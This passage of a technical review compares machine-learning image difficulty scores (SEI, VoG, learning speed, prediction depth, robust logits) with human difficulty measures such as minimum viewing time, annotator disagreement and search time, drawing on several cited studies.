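Li and colleagues count an image as mislabelled if its SEI falls below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they move some of the images to an invented extra class, so that these are certainly mislabelled, and take the average SEI of this group. With seven classes of skin lesion and 10,015 training images, the group has about 1,250 images. If real label errors had the same distribution of scores, roughly half of them would score above the cut-off and be missed. Li and colleagues describe the rule as partly heuristic.

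They report better detection than existing methods on medical images, and their tests include label errors modelled on a trained network's mistakes, which are more realistic than uniform errors. Even so, disagreement over time can't distinguish every rare image from a mislabelled one. If a dataset contains a single iron throne labelled "chair", the network may predict other classes until it memorises the label, just as it would if the label were wrong.

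### Averaging the scores

*Anatomy of a failure* does not try to separate the causes of difficulty. Its composite averages seven scores, including learning speed, VoG and prediction depth. The paper combines them because a single score risks singling out one subgroup and because each score captures a different aspect of difficulty.

The subgroup argument is stronger, because removing the hardest images could otherwise remove a pattern that many images share. The other argument assumes the scores differ more than they probably do. Four of the seven come from the network's outputs during training, and Kwok and colleagues found that a single shared ranking accounts for most of the variation among scores like these, so the average will mostly reproduce that ranking.

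Rescaling can also reduce a score's influence. Because each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one extreme image leaves the others in a narrow range. Suppose VoG runs from −1 to 19 because of a single outlier. An average image with a VoG of 0 is rescaled to 0.05, and a fairly hard one with a VoG of 1 to 0.1, so VoG would hardly affect the composite for most images. Averaging the ranks instead would avoid this.

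The composite suits the paper's purpose of estimating how much a network memorises. The experiment removes the hardest 5% of the training images, retrains the network, and checks whether it can still classify the removed images. An image that is hard for any reason is a candidate for memorisation, so mixing the causes of difficulty does no harm at this step.

The networks in *Anatomy of a failure* detect tumours in prostate tissue, either from photographs of stained slides or from infrared images of the same tissue. Removing the hardest 5% of training images raised test accuracy on the infrared images by 2.36 percentage points but had little effect on accuracy on the stained slides. The paper attributes the gain to removing misleading patterns that the infrared network relied on. The SVHN experiment suggests another possible explanation, that some of the removed images had wrong labels.

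Wrong labels could still have done more harm to the infrared network, although the stained slides have the same labels and their network did not benefit. Experts assigned the labels by looking at the stained slides, and an error that looks plausible on a stained slide need not look plausible in infrared. The composite score can't distinguish the two explanations. The separate scores might help, since a wrong label should show up as persistent disagreement during training. All seven are computed for every image before averaging, so keeping them alongside the composite takes no extra computation.

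## How the scores compare with human difficulty

An image that is hard for a network may be easy for people. For example, a CIFAR-10 network classified a side view of an airplane as a ship. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured human difficulty as how long people need to see a photograph before they can name the object in it. They compared this with three scores from a network, one of them a version of learning speed.

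### Minimum viewing time

For the experiment, Mayo and colleagues took 50 photographs from ImageNet and 50 from ObjectNet for each of 50 kinds of household object, such as bananas, hammers and umbrellas. ObjectNet is a test set of photographs that people took in their own homes, designed to remove cues that classifiers exploit in other datasets. The researchers cropped each photograph to a square around the object so that participants didn't have to search for it.

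The participants were 2,647 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In each trial, a worker saw a cross for half a second and then an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds (ms) or for ten seconds. A scrambled version of the image, called a mask, followed for half a second to interrupt further processing. The worker then chose one of the 50 object names, guessing if necessary. Random guesses are right 2% of the time. The five short durations were too brief for the worker to move their eyes and look again.

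Forty-two people saw each image, seven at each duration, and nobody was meant to see the same image twice. Mayo and colleagues removed 229 images because of wrong labels, bad crops or repeat viewers. This left 200,382 judgements of 4,771 images.

The minimum viewing time (MVT) of an image is the shortest duration at which most viewers name the object correctly, which here means at least four of the seven. Mayo and colleagues also count an image's wrong answers out of 42, which gives a finer scale. Two invented images show the difference:

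| Correct answers out of 7 at | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s | MVT | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 100 ms | 13 |
| Spatula | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 100 ms | 19 |

With seven viewers per duration, the MVT of a single image is a rough measurement, and no network score can predict its sampling noise. If 40% of all people could recognise an image at some duration, at least four of seven viewers would still recognise it 29% of the time, and the image would look easier than it is.

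Home monitors add more noise. Twelve people repeated the test in a laboratory on a fast monitor, using 200 of the images. With ten seconds of viewing, they were nearly 100% accurate, about ten percentage points better than the online workers. At 17 ms, they were half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home monitors display a 17 ms image for about twice that long.

People recognised most of the images quickly. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of measured performance on the two datasets comes from images that are easy for people. The quickly recognised images were typical examples of their class, while the slow ones were atypical in many ways, including poor lighting, blur and partly hidden objects. Kishida and Nakayama found the same pattern in the images that are easy and hard for networks. Mayo and colleagues also checked 16 annotated properties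 of the ImageNet photographs, such as pose, background and brightness, and found that none had a clear trend with MVT.

### Three network scores against viewing time

Mayo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and, after each epoch, used it to classify the experiment's images, which came from ImageNet's validation set and ObjectNet. They scored each image by its cumulative accuracy over the 90 epochs and called this the C-score's learning-speed proxy. Because the network never trained on these images, the score is closer to the C-score than ordinary learning speed is, and it resembles the age of acquisition that Chang and colleagues measured on text their language models had not seen.

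Their other scores were prediction depth and the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network misclassify the image. To find the smallest change, they moved every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

and increased $\epsilon$ until the prediction changed.

All three scores were related to MVT in the expected direction. When people needed longer to recognise images, the network learned those images later in training, settled on an answer for them at later layers, and misclassified them after smaller changes.

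For cumulative accuracy and prediction depth, the relationship held only for images that the trained network classified correctly. Cumulative accuracy was low for all misclassified images, whatever their MVT. This is probably a floor effect, since a network that is wrong about an unseen image after 90 epochs was probably wrong in most earlier epochs too. Cumulative confidence might still separate these images, because the probability of the right class can be 0.2 for one and 0.001 for another even when both are misclassified. The perturbation result also excludes 481 of the 3,296 correctly classified images, because the search found no $\epsilon$ that changed the network's prediction.

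The relationship also holds among correctly classified images, so the time at which the network learned an image gives information about human difficulty that its final answer does not. Without the split by correctness, the correlation could have come from final accuracy alone, because networks misclassify slow images more often and misclassified images have low cumulative accuracy.

### Half the variance, or 47.7%?

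Mayo and colleagues combined the three scores to predict whether an image needs a short view (17 or 50 ms), a medium one (100 to 250 ms) or a long one (10 seconds). The prediction was right for 47.7% of images, which should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. They also write in their introduction that the three scores account for about half of the variance in human difficulty. Unlike accuracy, explained variance measures how closely the predictions follow the measured values, and it is zero for a prediction no better than the overall average.

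Mayo and colleagues describe 47.7% as above chance, but whether it is depends on the sizes of the groups. The accuracies they report for each MVT imply that the short group contains a little under half of all the images, and more than half of those that the ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Always guessing "short" would then be about as accurate as using the three scores. The 47.7% is above chance only if they weighted the three groups equally, which would make chance 33%.

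As a rough estimate, if human difficulty and its prediction both follow bell curves and the groups are equal thirds, a prediction that explains half of the variance would put about 59% of the images in the right third. An accuracy of 47.7% corresponds to about a fifth of the variance. The results section gives only the classification accuracy, so "about half" may be a loose restatement of it. A fifth is the safer figure, and some of the unexplained variance must be noise in the MVTs.

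### ObjectNet is harder for networks but not for people

People found the two datasets about equally hard, judging by the very similar distributions of wrong-answer counts, but networks did not. The table shows the accuracy of two networks on the same cropped images, grouped by MVT. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images paired with text from the web, and the table uses the largest version that was public.

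| MVT | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 80.5% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 73.9% | 70.1% |
| All images | 87.1% | 60.0% | 92.0% | 86.9% |

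Accuracy falls as MVT rises in all four columns, so images that are hard for people tend to be hard for both networks. But the ResNet-50 does much worse on ObjectNet at every MVT, and its gap between the datasets grows from 14 points on the easiest images to 38 on the hardest. CLIP's overall gap is only 5 points. ObjectNet's extra difficulty for the ResNet-50 therefore comes largely from the network's training data, not from the photographs.

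Any difficulty score computed from the ResNet-50 has this problem. Pooling the two datasets and ranking the images by cumulative accuracy would concentrate ObjectNet photographs at the hard end, although people find them no harder than the other images. Comparing images within one dataset avoids most of it. Mayo and colleagues write that ObjectNet is significantly harder according to model-based difficulty scores, including VoG, but they did not compute VoG.

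Human difficulty also depends on the conditions of the test. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people answered questions about images and were 8.8 points more accurate with unlimited viewing time than after an 80 ms glimpse. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the glimpse condition, but only six beat people who knew what to look for and had time to look. Of the 518 questions that people in the latter condition answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. Such questions have thus become rare, at least on this test.

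### A finished network's logit does better

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) compared the same three scores with a simpler one. Participants saw ImageNet photographs for 17 ms and chose among 16 kinds of animal. A blank screen rather than a mask followed each photograph, so visual processing could continue after the photograph disappeared.

The simpler score is the logit of the true class in a fully trained ResNet-50. It worked best when the network was robust, meaning it was trained on images altered to raise its loss. This training teaches a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. The robust network's logit predicted human errors better than learning speed, prediction depth and the smallest successful perturbation combined, and adding those three to the logit did not improve the prediction. Computing learning speed and prediction depth from a robust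 network did not make them better predictors.

Talbot and colleagues measured learning speed by the first epoch in which the network got an image right. This is a cruder measure than the average over epochs that Mayo and colleagues used, because one lucky guess can determine an image's score. The comparison may therefore understate how closely learning speed matches human difficulty.

In another analysis, the robust logit predicted whether a person's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The highest AUROC possible from the image alone is below 1, because people disagree about the same image. For example, if people were 90% accurate on half of the images and 50% accurate on the rest, a predictor that used each image's exact rate would reach only 0.74.

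The robust logit also predicted human errors early in training. Its AUROC stopped rising well before the network's accuracy did, so the logit can indicate which images people find hard before the network classifies well.

Talbot and colleagues then changed the images to raise the network's score for the right class, following the input gradient of the true logit minus the average of the competing logits. People recognised the changed images more often, and larger changes helped more. The same procedure with an ordinary network had a negligible effect. The input gradients of an ordinary network therefore seem to point to changes that affect the network's output but not people's recognition, which matters for any score built on those gradients.

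A fully trained model's confidence also tracks human accuracy on a different task. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested VGGT, a model that estimates depth from several views of a scene, on judging whether photographs show the same object. People were 63.0% accurate on the trials where the model was least confident and 92.5% accurate on those where it was most confident. Confidence explained 69% of the variance in human accuracy across 30 groups of trials. Averaging within groups removes most of the noise, so the figure would be much lower for single trials and isn't comparable to the half or the fifth above.

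### Other measures of human difficulty

Viewing time is only one way to measure what people find hard. Others use different tasks and capture different things:

| Measure | What people do | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ease | say which of two images a network will get right | what people expect of networks |
| Annotator disagreement | label the image independently | whether several labels are plausible |
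| Stated confidence | rate how sure they are | how hard the image feels |
| Search time | look for a named object | clutter as well as recognition |
| Pairwise comparison | pick the harder of two images | difficulty as people judge it |

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 networks that differed in architecture, optimiser, seed and other settings. All 13 classified the same 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images correctly and all 13 misclassified another 14.3%. Nine observers then saw 149 pairs of images, each with one from the first group and one from the second, and picked the one they thought would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time, and individual observers ranged from 72% to 89%.

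The pairs came from the two extremes, so the task was much easier than ranking all the images. Only two of the nine observers knew nothing about research on convolutional networks. The others may have relied on what they knew about typical network errors rather than on how hard they found the images themselves.

In a follow-up, eight observers described 300 images. The networks averaged 61% accuracy on images whose presentation the observers found normal and 34% on those whose presentation they found very odd. Accuracy was 64% on images where the observers saw a clear main category and 37% where they saw none. Meding and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains which images are hard. The study defines difficulty by the networks' final answers, so it relates human judgments to something like the C-score, not to learning speed.

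**Annotator disagreement.** CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels per test image, is the standard dataset of repeated human labels for photographs. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) sorted the same test images into seven levels, from those that every participant recognised (7,929 images) to those that none did. Network accuracy also fell from level to level, but less steeply than human accuracy, and almost all the networks beat people at the hardest levels. Much of this difference arises because the levels are defined by human errors, so human accuracy must fall to zero at the last one.

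*Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) uses a related measure for ImageNet, human selection frequency, which is how often annotators chose an image as an example of its class. The paper tracks networks' confidence during training for five groups of images ordered by this frequency. It also uses how heavily an image has been degraded as a second measure of human difficulty.

The clearest link between annotator disagreement and training behaviour comes from text data. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators agreed on most examples with high cumulative confidence. Once cumulative confidence was known, the standard deviation of the correct label's probability over training added little information about agreement. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found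 the same link between cumulative confidence and agreement in three datasets of subjective judgements.

The scores should agree to some extent with human difficulty. If 60% of annotators would call a certain kind of comment offensive, similar comments in the training data will carry both labels, and the model minimises its cross-entropy loss on them by predicting a probability of 0.6. Cumulative confidence therefore partly reflects how consistently people labelled similar examples. This is a reason to expect learning speed to track annotator disagreement more closely than it tracks viewing time, though nobody seems to have compared the two relationships directly on the same images.

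**Stated confidence.** *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge whether a sentence follows from a text or an image and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was highest where all annotators agreed, but it stayed fairly high even where they were split. Some disagreements are thus between confident people with different readings, and a measure of confidence alone would miss them.

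In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) compared people's stated confidence with a network's on ten sampled photographs. For two of them, people reported medium to high confidence while the network's was low. Ten images are too few to measure how common this difference is.

**Search time.** In *How hard can it be?*, Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017) timed 736 people as they answered questions about 11,540 photographs, such as whether the next image contains a bicycle. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, one person's times had a $\tau$ of 0.562 with the group's mean times, so the two rankings put 78% of pairs in the same order.

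Search took longer when an image contained more kinds of object ($\tau$ = 0.33) or more objects (0.32), and when the objects were off-centre (0.29) or small. Visual complexity alone is a weaker predictor. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) gives the example of a photograph full of carrots, which is complex but quick to understand.

Ionescu and colleagues also list the average search difficulty of each of the 20 object classes next to the precision of a strong network of the time. The two easy-to-hard rankings of the classes have a correlation of 0.74. Birds, cats and airplanes are easy for both people and the network, while chairs and potted plants are hard for both.

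Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, generated 36,000 images at three intended levels of difficulty, such as a dog in full view, partly hidden and almost completely hidden. People compared pairs of images, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a ranking by giving each image a strength $s$ and assuming that people pick image $i$ over image $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. The ranking had a correlation of 0.883 with the intended levels.

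Huang and colleagues then tested finished networks on sets of one easy, one medium and one hard image. In 80 to 90% of the sets, the network did not get a harder image right while missing an easier one. They take this as a sign of human-like learning, but a network could score this well even if its answers within a set were unrelated. A network that is right on 90% of easy, 70% of medium and 40% of hard images, with independent answers, would follow the pattern in 81% of sets. The result therefore shows little more than that accuracy falls with intended difficulty.

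### How well generic scores predict doctors' errors

Photographs of household objects are familiar to everyone, so a test on medical images, where people need training, is a useful contrast. Hannemose, Sundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Was that so hard?*, measured difficulty by the errors of medical students on 1,723 images of skin lesions, with at least eight students per image. For 204 images of eardrums, four specialists gave a diagnosis and rated how certain they were. The difficulty of an eardrum image was

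$$1 - \mu_{\text{correct}}\,\mu_{\text{certainty}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct diagnoses and $\mu_{\text{certainty}}$ the average certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If three of the four specialists are right and their average certainty is 0.8, the difficulty is 0.4.

| Score | Skin lesions ($\tau$) | Eardrums ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.118 | 0.216 |
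| One minus the probability of the true class | 0.176 | 0.261 |
| Best score without human difficulty data | 0.247 | 0.440 |
| Best score trained on human difficulty data | 0.398 | 0.517 |

The second row is the counterpart of cumulative confidence for a finished network. It orders 59% of the skin-lesion pairs and 63% of the eardrum pairs as people do, compared with 50% by chance. As in the animal experiment, a score that uses the true label does better than one that does not. When Hannemose and colleagues compared each specialist with the others on the eardrums, the specialists reached a $\tau$ of only 0.570, so the best score there is close to the limit set by how well people agree.

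The best score that uses no human data measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours in a network's feature space share its class. On the eardrum images, dividing this score by its class average raised $\tau$ from 0.143 to 0.440. This suggests that normalising within the class, as VoG also does, can help to predict human difficulty in some datasets.

### VoG and the Jacobian norm

No published study appears to have compared VoG or the Jacobian norm with human difficulty on the same images. Novak and colleagues compared the norm at individual images only with the network's loss. The smallest successful perturbation, $\epsilon$, in the study by Mayo and colleagues is not a reliable substitute for the Jacobian norm because it also depends on the margin, as does the safe distance in *Neural Expansion*. A link between $\epsilon$ and viewing time could therefore come entirely from the margin,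 even if viewing time had no link with the Jacobian norm.

The closest evidence for VoG comes from text, where Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) computed it for SNLI in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*. The sentence pairs with the highest scores in their examples are labelled "-", which SNLI uses when its annotators reached no majority. We would expect this if VoG tracked disagreement between people. However, the label itself may have produced the extreme scores, because "-" is not one of the three classes the model predicts, and VoG uses the label both to choose the logit and to normalise the score. Anand and colleagues write that examples with high and low scores frequently match what people find hard and easy, but they do not measure this.

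Testing the scores against the judgements from Mayo and colleagues would take little compute, because those judgements are public and Agarwal and colleagues released three late checkpoints of an ImageNet network. Computing VoG for all 4,771 images would take 14,313 backward passes. Computing the Jacobian norm for the 50 classes in the experiment would take 238,550 at one checkpoint, less than a fifth of an epoch of ImageNet training.

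The uncropped original images would be a fairer test of VoG, with new viewing times measured for them, because Mayo and colleagues cropped the images to the object, which removes the cluttered backgrounds typical of many high-VoG images. The raw scores should be tested as well as the class-normalised ones, because normalisation would hide any link with human difficulty that comes from differences between classes, such as chairs being harder than birds. The results of Talbot and colleagues suggest computing both scores from a robust network as well as an ordinary one, because only the robust network's input gradients pointed to changes that people noticed.
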